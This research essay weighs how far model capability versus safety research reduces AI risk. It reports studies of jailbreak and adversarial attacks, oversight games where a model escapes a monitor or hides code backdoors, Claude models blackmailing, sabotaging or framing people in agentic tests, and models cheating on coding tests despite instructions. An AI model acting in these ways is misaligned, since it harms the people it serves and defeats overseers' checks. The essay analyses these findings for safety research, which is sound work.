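The clearest experiment on model size concerns adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models all learned from the same text and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers trained each model in the same way to do simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam. They then used an automated attack that adds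 a short string to the input to make the model change a correct answer.

Without any defence, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. In classifying film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In detecting spam, one model was more than 50 times the size of another but easier to fool. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

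The researchers then gave all the models the same defence, adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added the successful attacks to its training data, and trained it again. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but more computing power in total, because each round required more. Whether capability made the problem easier therefore depends on how one measures research effort. Larger models are easier to defend if the scarce resource is examples of attacks or the time of the people who find them, but harder to defend if it is computing power.

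The defence also generalised better in larger models. When the researchers inserted the string near the end of the input rather than at the very end, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones kept much less. But the training didn't reliably protect models of any size when the string came at the beginning.

Attackers can buy more computing power too. At every model size, doubling both sides' computing power favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so defence might eventually take less computing power than attack. But this extrapolates from models that mostly sorted text into two categories, and even the largest were small compared with today's leading models.

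The evidence from image recognition is also mixed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points, largely regardless of how developers had trained the models. But these were attacks such as random disturbances, shapes covering part of the picture, and standard collections of altered images. Ren and colleagues also found that more accurate image models did better on naturally confusing pictures (a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy) but somewhat worse on pictures that an attacker had optimised to fool the model (−0.42). Larger models may therefore handle unusual inputs better without being any better at resisting a deliberate attacker.

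### The same model with more time to think

Researchers can also vary capability without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which forty people tried to get forbidden content out of OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were facing. The model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest level. Since its training was the same throughout, the extra reasoning must have helped.

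This benefit doesn't seem to extend to every model. In the competition to attack AI agents, switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning (0.48 against 0.52), although one pair of models is weak evidence. More reasoning probably helps only if the model uses it to consider whether it should answer, since it can also use it to work out how to do what the attacker wants.

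### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

For scalable oversight, it matters how capable the supervisor is relative to the model it supervises. Ren and colleagues could only show that the benchmarks used in this research reward general ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested oversight more directly by having AI models play against each other, one as a guard and the other trying to get something past it.

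The researchers used four games. In Mafia, villagers try to find the secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is arguing for the truth. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another tries to notice it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The researchers gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these with a rating of its general ability. In chess, where the Elo system comes from, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

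Capability affected each game differently. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, so judges would gain if everyone's models improved by the same amount. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the saboteur more than the guard. Stronger saboteurs were no better at hiding their flaws, but they more often produced a flaw that worked. In Mafia, both sides improved, and the villagers improved faster.

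Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final model were 400 points more capable than the first guard. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then guards the next. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Larger capability gaps lowered the rate in all four.

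More capable models may help with oversight if the guards become more capable too, but a large capability gap between the guard and the model it oversees hurts the guard in every game. The choice of method also matters a lot, since Debate did about five times as well as Wargames at the same gap. These results come from games, and a model that plays at escaping may behave quite differently from one that could really escape.

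### What models learn from human text

The most common explanation for why capability should bring any safety is that language models learn from human writing. Knowing that people resent broken promises helps a model predict how a story continues after somebody breaks one. Developers pay for this training to make models capable, so safety researchers get a model that understands human values at no extra cost. Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso as saying that models now understand these values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further and writes that models also inherit humanlike *motivations* from the text. His company builds on this by training Claude with a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave.

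More capable models are much better at identifying what people consider wrong, as measured by ETHICS, which supports the claim that understanding comes with capability. The main objection is that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee acting on it. Ren and colleagues draw a comparison with sociopaths, who can be intelligent and know what is moral without acting on it. In their data, models that scored higher on ETHICS also tended to be more sycophantic.

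Wang and colleagues found a similar gap. They asked models to read records of AI agents' actions and judge whether the behaviour was unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were considerably better at this (correlation of 0.71). Yet in the original group, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets themselves.

Sehwag and colleagues tested whether models act on what they have been told. Each model had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explained the consequences of using the harmful tool and warned the model not to use it. The safe tool then kept returning errors, while the researchers added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of money. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing harmful tools. When the researchers gave those tools harmless-sounding names, the score rose to 59.3%. The descriptions and warnings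 were the same, so the model seems to have responded mostly to the name.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that understanding automatically produces good behaviour, but much less against the weaker claim that understanding makes good behaviour easier to train. A model that already knows what blackmail is and why people object to it may need only a few examples to stop, which would fit how easily Anthropic removed the behaviour from Claude. However, human text also contains plenty of bad examples, and Anthropic traced the blackmail to training on that text.

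In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that training on text would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment. In *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, he says he has since lowered that to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors and haven't developed aims of their own, even as they grew much larger.

He is more worried about what comes after this training. A language model can imitate many characters, and further training by trial and error favours the ones that do well at the tasks. A weak model can play a villainous AI from science fiction, which is easy to spot. A much more capable model could play a superintelligent AI the way it predicts a real one would behave, and a misaligned character of this kind may be good at hiding its misalignment. So the same training on human text could produce misbehaviour that is easy to find in a weak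 model and very hard to find in a more capable one.

The advantage from human text may also fade if developers train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce agents with their own long-term goals, instead of bringing out a character learned from text. These agents would still understand human values but could use that understanding to appear aligned. When he wrote this in late 2025, developers had done little such training.

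## Whether more safety work brings more safety at equal capability

To see what safety work contributes, researchers have to hold capability constant and vary the safety work. The cleanest way is to train copies of one model on different safety data, because any difference in behaviour must then come from the data. Comparisons between companies or between safety problems are broader but leave more room for other explanations.

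### How Anthropic stopped the blackmail

Leike reports that Anthropic stopped agentic misalignment, such as blackmail, but says little about how. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind this result. The researchers mostly gave Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 further training, then tested it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Both models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published these scenarios, so the initial training data could not have included them.

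The researchers first needed to know why Claude 4 models misbehaved. The evidence pointed to a gap in the safety training, rather than to some part of the training accidentally rewarding the misbehavior. The vast majority of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which didn't show the model using tools to carry out a task. The model seems to have treated an unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. One clue was that Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

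The obvious remedy, showing the model thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, barely worked. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained why it refused. The researchers then tried something less direct, conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| What the researchers added to Sonnet 4's training | Amount (tokens, the word fragments a model reads) | Rate of misbehaviour |
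|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution as closely as possible. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%.

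Capability was practically the same in all these runs, so the differences must come from the training data, which researchers chose. These runs are close to the missing comparison with a Sonnet 4.5 trained without the new material, but they cover only small and mid-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues applied the methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on whether the methods work equally well as models grow.

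### A cheap fix is evidence for both explanations

The experiments support the view that effort matters. Sonnet 4 was already a capable model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and it still misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The misbehavior stopped only after people found the cause, tried the obvious remedy, saw it fail and looked for a better one.

They also support the view that the problem was easy. Three million tokens is very little text for AI training, and Sonnet 4 produced the advice itself by writing the dilemmas, answering them and correcting its answers. The model that blackmailed people in the tests could therefore already recognize and write good answers, and the training mainly had to get it to act accordingly. An AI trained only by playing games against itself could not have written this ethical advice.

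These two findings are compatible because progress is effort multiplied by productivity. The blackmail rate would presumably have stayed near 22% with no effort to reduce it, and the same effort would have achieved far less without the knowledge that models absorb from human text. Neither factor alone explains why the blackmail stopped.

Getting a result with little effort shows that the work was very productive on average, but it is much weaker evidence of what another researcher would have added. Once a test shows a rate of zero, further work can't improve that result. The effort is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the failed datasets, the tests that exposed the problem and the constitution that guided the answers, as well as the three million tokens that finally worked. Eleven people signed the paper, although Leike credits Kutasov, a colleague, with most of the work.

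### What a rate of zero can hide

The blackmail rate has been near zero since Sonnet 4.5, but that doesn't always reflect better behavior outside the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios much like those in the test. It passed, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which never saw those scenarios. In the experiments, too, training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehavior on the test without improving results in the wider audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. The blackmail rate alone would therefore overstate how much this work improved safety.

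Models also tend to recognise these particular scenarios as tests, so Anthropic no longer relies on them as its main evidence about agentic misalignment, according to its system card for Opus 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, the rates of research sabotage and framing stayed the same, and blackmail rose slightly under some versions of the procedure. If the suppression worked as intended, test awareness explains at most a small part of the improvement.

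Anthropic's removal of a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of tests also allows a before-and-after comparison, but a much rougher one. Awareness fell, but according to the system card, the finished model still raised the possibility of a test more often than Opus 4.1 and about as often as Sonnet 4.5. The removal seems only to have undone an increase that arose during development.

The problem also came back. A commentary on a later system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, although Petri, Anthropic's public auditing tool, gave the opposite result. New training data can bring back a problem that researchers removed from an earlier model, so some safety work has to continue just to keep things as they are. On a graph of the results, this work would appear to achieve nothing. The models of logarithmic returns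 leave out this maintenance because they assume that solved problems do not return.

### Comparing developers

Comparing companies offers a larger-scale test, because they put very different amounts of work into safety. FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

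Nobody publishes comparable figures for what these companies spend on safety. A rough substitute is the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the July grades. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* offers a broader measure of results, with preliminary safety scores out of 100 for 17 models.

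| Developer | Safety grade, July 2026 | FAR.AI's attacks on safeguards | EuroSafeAI score of its best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Held | 81 |
| OpenAI | C | Held | 76 |
| Google | C | Broke for under $300 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | Fail | Not among the four | 73 |
| xAI | Fail | Broke for under $300 | 71 |

The company with the best grade has the best results and a company with a failing grade has the worst, as one would expect if effort matters. The middle of the table fits this pattern less well, because Google has the same grade as OpenAI but its safeguards broke, and DeepSeek failed the index but scored as well as Google. Staff numbers don't explain this either, since McAleese's figures imply about 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, though he was guessing from publications.

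The gaps also depend on what is measured. FAR.AI found a sharp divide, whereas only ten points separate Anthropic from xAI in EuroSafeAI's scores. Each EuroSafeAI score averages three parts, and on one part most models get more than 90 out of 100, which brings the totals closer together. On the part that varies most, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 74 and Grok 4.20 gets 53.

Similar gaps appeared a year earlier, when Grok 4 did worse than GPT-5, released the same summer, in Anthropic's first run of Petri. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, ran the same six tests of risky behaviour on all the leading models. Its newsletter, *AISN #66*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came out safest.

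Comparisons between companies are hard to interpret, mainly because companies want different things. xAI may be less able to build good safeguards, or it may prefer a product with fewer restrictions. A company that cares about safety will probably hire more safety researchers and also accept more refusals, delays and costs, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the research from the effect of the company's caution. The models also differ in capability and training data.

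Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed, and its proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers were already using. A lack of research therefore doesn't explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke. More safety work at these two companies would probably have made their models safer, but much of it would have been engineering to put existing methods into use. The gap between developers is good evidence that this kind of work makes models safer, but weak evidence about the value of new discoveries, which lagging companies may not adopt either.

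Comparing models from one company avoids some of these difficulties. In Anthropic's audit of autumn 2025, Opus 4.5 scored more than 60% better on misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.1, released that summer. Haiku 4.5, a small model, came second. Greater capability can hardly explain why it beat the much larger Opus 4.1, and the company's priorities had presumably not changed much within a few months. But Anthropic had been revising its safety training in response to the failures of Claude 4. Other parts of the training changed too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the safety training caused the improvement, but it fits the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 well.

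### Where more work brought less

The blackmail fix worked, but other problems may not respond in the same way. Anthropic also tests whether its models cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that produces the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. It worked on two closely related forms of this problem over the same few months, with very different results. On difficult tasks that had led earlier models to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 14% for Opus 4.1 to 0% for Opus 4.5. On tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, it fell only from 80% to 55%. When explicitly instructed not to cheat and to report an impossible task, Opus 4.5 still cheated 35% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.5.

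Image recognition has the longest record of hard work with modest results. About ten years before the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, researchers discovered that they could make an AI model misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a model identifies correctly with 88% confidence. After an invisible change, the same model is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole.

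Attackers find adversarial examples with the same mathematics that developers use to train models. During training, an algorithm repeatedly works out how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors. An attacker works out how to adjust an image's pixels to increase the error, without changing the model. Anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it, which makes defences unusually easy to check. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence works.

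By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years, yet made "very limited progress". Many of the defences didn't work at all. He describes a paper from a leading security conference in which the attack used to test the defence made the model *more* accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

The best defences improved for a while. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by about 3% of their range. In 2020 progress looked roughly linear, and at that rate defences would have reached about 90% accuracy under attack some four years later, but progress levelled off. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported a record of 73.71%, about three points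 above the previous best. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the highest figure on the main public leaderboard as 75.28%.

That model's robustness also reduces its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The gap is larger on harder collections of images. On unaltered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the ten most robust models average 13 points below the best ordinary one.

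These figures may exaggerate the failure. In the 2024 study, people also misclassified many of the altered pictures that the best model got wrong. Some attacks had evidently changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so 100% was never attainable. Carlini says the problem may have been too hard, since it gives the attacker complete access to the model. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024, so it can't show whether progress stopped because the problem was too hard or because researchers lost interest and moved to language models. The 9,000 papers are also a poor measure of useful effort if a large share proposed defences that someone soon broke.

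### Is the same thing happening with language models?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models are even harder to protect than image classifiers. An image classifier has one task and an attacker may change each pixel only slightly, whereas a language model has countless tasks, an attacker may write anything, and nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer. Automated attacks on text work badly enough that human experts still find the strongest ones, so a defence can pass every automated test and fail as soon as a skilled person tries to break it. Carlini, a co-author, said in his talk that he doesn't think anyone knows how to check a language model defence properly. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

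That title is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's finding that a newer system's safeguards against biological misuse took hours instead of minutes to break, or with the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack. But they argue that developers have reduced how often a typical attack succeeds while hardly improving the worst case, and that most models still give harmful answers to somebody who tries hard enough. The institute's results support this, since it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

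Part of the disagreement is about which problem developers need to solve. Nobody has built a model that no input can fool. Companies have instead surrounded their models with filters and monitoring, which make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that these layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't check how secure such complicated, secret systems are. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Layered safeguards partly follow that advice, and effort seems to have achieved much more on this easier version of the problem. The choice of problem can therefore matter more than the number of people working on it.

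It also helps explain why the blackmail was so much easier to stop. Kutasov and colleagues needed the model to behave well only in the situations they tested. Their results don't show that it would behave well in the worst situation a determined opponent could construct.

### The stalled work on fuzzy tasks

Safety research can stall even without an attacker. Anthropic's scalable oversight research stalled in 2025 on what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, such as choosing a promising research direction. This research matters more in the long term than the blackmail fix, because people will need a way to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge.

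Leike's best guess is that researchers lacked suitable test tasks. To find out whether a method helps, they need tasks with answers they already trust. On the fuzzy tasks that met this condition, models did no better when they reasoned for longer, so methods that rely on better reasoning had nothing to improve. If he is right, the year's results reflect the lack of suitable tasks more than the feasibility of oversight, and better tasks might make later effort much more productive.

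Greenblatt is more positive about scalable oversight as a whole. He told Transformer that its basic methods have worked better than he expected, even though people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He and Leike may both be right, because basic methods can do well on tasks that people can check with some help and still fail on fuzzy ones. One company's disappointing year is also a much shorter trial than the decade of work on images.

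Leike points out that researchers can measure progress in many other parts of alignment, and this surely helped with the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues could train a model on a new dataset, test whether the blackmail rate had fallen, then change the dataset and try again. Anthropic had no comparably good test for fuzzy tasks. But good measurement isn't enough to make a problem tractable. Research on adversarial examples had one of the best tests in the field, and progress still stalled.

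### Why one figure for the whole field misleads

These cases differ so much that an average return on safety research would describe none of them. Suppose a field divides its work equally between two equally important problems. Its first doubling of effort solves all of the first problem and 2% of the second, so the average progress is 51%. A funder who expects the same from the next doubling would greatly overestimate its benefit, because the first problem is already solved and solving another 2% of the second is an average gain of only 1%.

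The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In early 2025, someone who judged all of AI safety by the record on adversarial examples would have had little reason to fund work on blackmail by AI models, but that work turned out to be well worth funding.

Real averages are also biased. They make the typical problem look more tractable than it is, because successes are reported more often than failures. A fix that works quickly gets into the next model and a published paper, while a year of failed attempts may get a paragraph in a blog post. Leike's candour about the fuzzy tasks is useful partly because companies rarely describe research that made no progress.

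An average also treats all progress as equally important, although rapid progress in preventing blackmail may not make up for a lack of progress in oversight. Deciding where the next researcher should go requires knowing how much more work on a particular problem would achieve, and even that depends heavily on the approach. For example, Anthropic got roughly the same drop in misbehaviour from 3 million tokens of one kind of data as from 85 million of another.

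## How easier problems and more research affect each other

Easier problems and more research often work together. Stopping Claude's blackmail, for example, took both the understanding of ethics that the model had picked up from human writing and researchers who used it to develop a remedy. Problems that become easier attract researchers, whose work makes other problems easier, though good news can also drive researchers away.

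### Workable problems attract researchers

Researchers prefer problems where they can get results. The three leading machine learning conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024, after capable language models had become easier to study. The conferences also grew, but if safety's share of accepted papers had stayed the same, they would have accepted only about 136 safety papers in 2024.

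Much of this research needs more access to a model than a chat window provides. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Georgetown University's research centre CSET examined more than 250 publications that used open models, whose weights (the parameters a model has learned) anyone can download. It found that five of the eight main ways of using a model in research require the weights, and two more mostly require them. It also found that researchers with closed models did little more than send prompts and study the answers. Interpretability, the largest safety subfield, depends heavily on access to weights, and good open models became common only in 2023.

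Publicity or money could also explain the jump. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made AI a subject of public debate within weeks. Its publicity and workable models arrived at about the same time, so timing can't separate their effects. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on 323 dated events, counts 427 safety preprints in 2022, 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a broader definition of safety, also finds an especially big jump in 2023. The increase reached conferences later because authors submit papers about half a year in advance.

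The topics people chose are more informative. Preprints on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of real models, rose from 81 in 2022 to 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. The mathematical work on agent foundations, which doesn't need a language model, hardly grew. If publicity alone had drawn people in, some of them should have gone into subfields like that one. AI ethics also kept roughly the same share of papers at the conferences throughout, although the public debate about chatbots covered bias and misinformation too.

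Publicity probably still mattered, because safety papers remained rare through 2022 even though OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019. A lack of workable problems could also explain this, since GPT-2 could barely follow instructions and there was little point in trying to jailbreak it. Publicity may have brought people to the field, while the available models determined what they worked on.

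Funding fits the pattern less well. Open Philanthropy's yearly giving for technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. (These figures exclude the security and fieldbuilding grants counted in the $168 million mentioned earlier.) The FTX Future Fund, another large donor, collapsed in November 2022, just before the number of papers began to rise sharply. The money was also distributed differently across research areas than the papers were. Interpretability received about $1 million in traceable grants, whereas evaluations received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

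Growth by country is also evidence against funding as the main cause. The field's largest donors are American, but ETO's *AI safety* reports that the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139% in Germany and 365% in China. China started with fewer articles, which makes fast growth easier.

Money may still have an effect. A grant made in 2021 may pay for a doctoral student whose first paper appears in 2024, and the grant records leave out what companies spend on their own researchers. But most of the new papers came from people with no known backing from safety organisations or funders, so grants can hardly be the main reason for the jump.

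### How research makes later research easier

A team testing a lie detector for AI needs a model that lies, and it needs to know when the model is lying. Waiting for one to turn up would take a long time, and even then the team couldn't be sure what the model was hiding. Researchers therefore train the flaw into a model on purpose. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use.

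Model organisms help answer several questions, such as Transformer's example of how hard it is to make a model misbehave. If it is easy, similar misbehaviour will probably appear in ordinary models too. Researchers can also test remedies on model organisms, which Hubinger values as "a testing ground for iteration". In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which some researchers hid a goal in a model and others had to work out what it was. Anthropic tested its automated auditor in much the same way, on three known saboteurs.

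A planted flaw may differ from one that develops by itself, though. A lie detector could work perfectly on a model that researchers trained to lie and fail on one that learned to lie because lying earned it rewards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI Security Institute, treats the relevance of a model organism to a real system as one of the difficult judgments in alignment research. Experts can disagree about it even when the experiment went well.

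Tools and datasets also make later research easier. Once one team has published a good test for deception, the next team can work on a remedy. The constant β in the Jones equation therefore combines two opposing effects, because better tools speed up later work while running out of easy problems slows it down.

### AI systems as safety researchers

More capable models can also do some of the research. According to *Alignment is not solved*, by January 2026 Claude was running standard experiments at Anthropic mostly on its own and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

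In the informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers gave a rough estimate of this help, valuing their AI tools as much as 10–25% of their staff. If 75 people with the tools produce as much as 100 without them, the tools raise each person's output by a third. If it takes 90 people, the increase is 11%. The true gain would be smaller if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, because losing a quarter of them would then reduce output by less than a quarter. The managers also work for the company that makes the tools, and they had experienced only one of the two situations they were comparing.

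*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested automated alignment researchers (AI systems that carry out alignment research with little human help) on the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one that makes mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of Claude's best methods on Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

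In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking, to a team of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then proposed methods and used them to train a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. These five shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

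The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, whose scores were combined with a geometric mean, so a method got no credit if the model failed to improve on even one test. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests, and the researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

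The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on capabilities.

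Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* repeats the caveat. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test an idea, look at the score and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A fairer comparison would let the people run experiments for as long as the agents did. Anthropic also reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average for six ideas. Claude's method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

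The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in quality. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training chips, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Even if people with more time would have found equally good methods, a company could afford far more attempts by Claude.

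The agents still depended heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4%. This is a rare measurement of how much earlier research helps later research, but it comes from one run with the survey and one without.

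In another test, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a way to close 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a model can help align a slightly stronger one, at least where there are good tests. But Anthropic's normal training also has to address many problems besides these ten, so the two amounts of work aren't comparable.

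The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better. All ten problems had published tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about the fuzzy tasks on which Anthropic's own researchers got stuck in 2025.

### Why many AI researchers can make the same mistake

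A thousand copies of Claude aren't equivalent to a thousand independent researchers, because the copies have the same weights and learned from the same data. If one overlooks a flaw in an experiment, the others probably will too. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Much of this self-correction is lost if one model does most of the research.

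Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will mistake the second situation for the first. Each study could report its own uncertainty accurately, and the combined conclusion would still be far too confident.

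AI agents that do research can also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read it. Training may also make mistakes harder to find, because agents learn to produce work that human reviewers approve of. The errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. And if agents produce ten times as much research, reviewers will have less time for each piece.

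In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such errors. In AI safety, a company may release a misaligned model before then. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would help against random errors but not against an error that every copy makes.

Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they judged methods by test results rather than expert opinion. But the agents were copies of Opus 4.8, and the same model monitored them for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. If Opus 4.8 tends not to recognize some other kind of cheating, the monitor would probably miss it.

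Some evidence suggests that copies think alike. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own approaches, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept their ideas varied and led to better results. In the later experiment, however, varying the starting directions had no effect. Converging on the same idea is also less worrying than converging on the same mistake, because the idea may be the best one available.

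Human researchers have shared blind spots too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. But AI researchers' errors may be more similar to each other and harder to notice, and nobody has measured by how much. Until someone does, it's unclear how much research effort a thousand copies of an AI researcher should count as.

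### When good news and useful methods backfire

Progress on AI safety can also lead people to put less effort into it. Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A month later, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the probability of AI causing human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes any further progress on alignment. Transformer reports both changes of mind. Someone who shares Dalrymple's new estimate could still reasonably work on AI safety, but has less reason than before to choose it over other problems.

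If researchers leave, it may look as if the problem never became easier. Suppose better models let each of 100 researchers get 25% more done, and 20 of them leave because the problem no longer seems urgent. The remaining 80 get as much done as all 100 did before. Whether the departures were a mistake depends on whether the remaining problems have become easier too.

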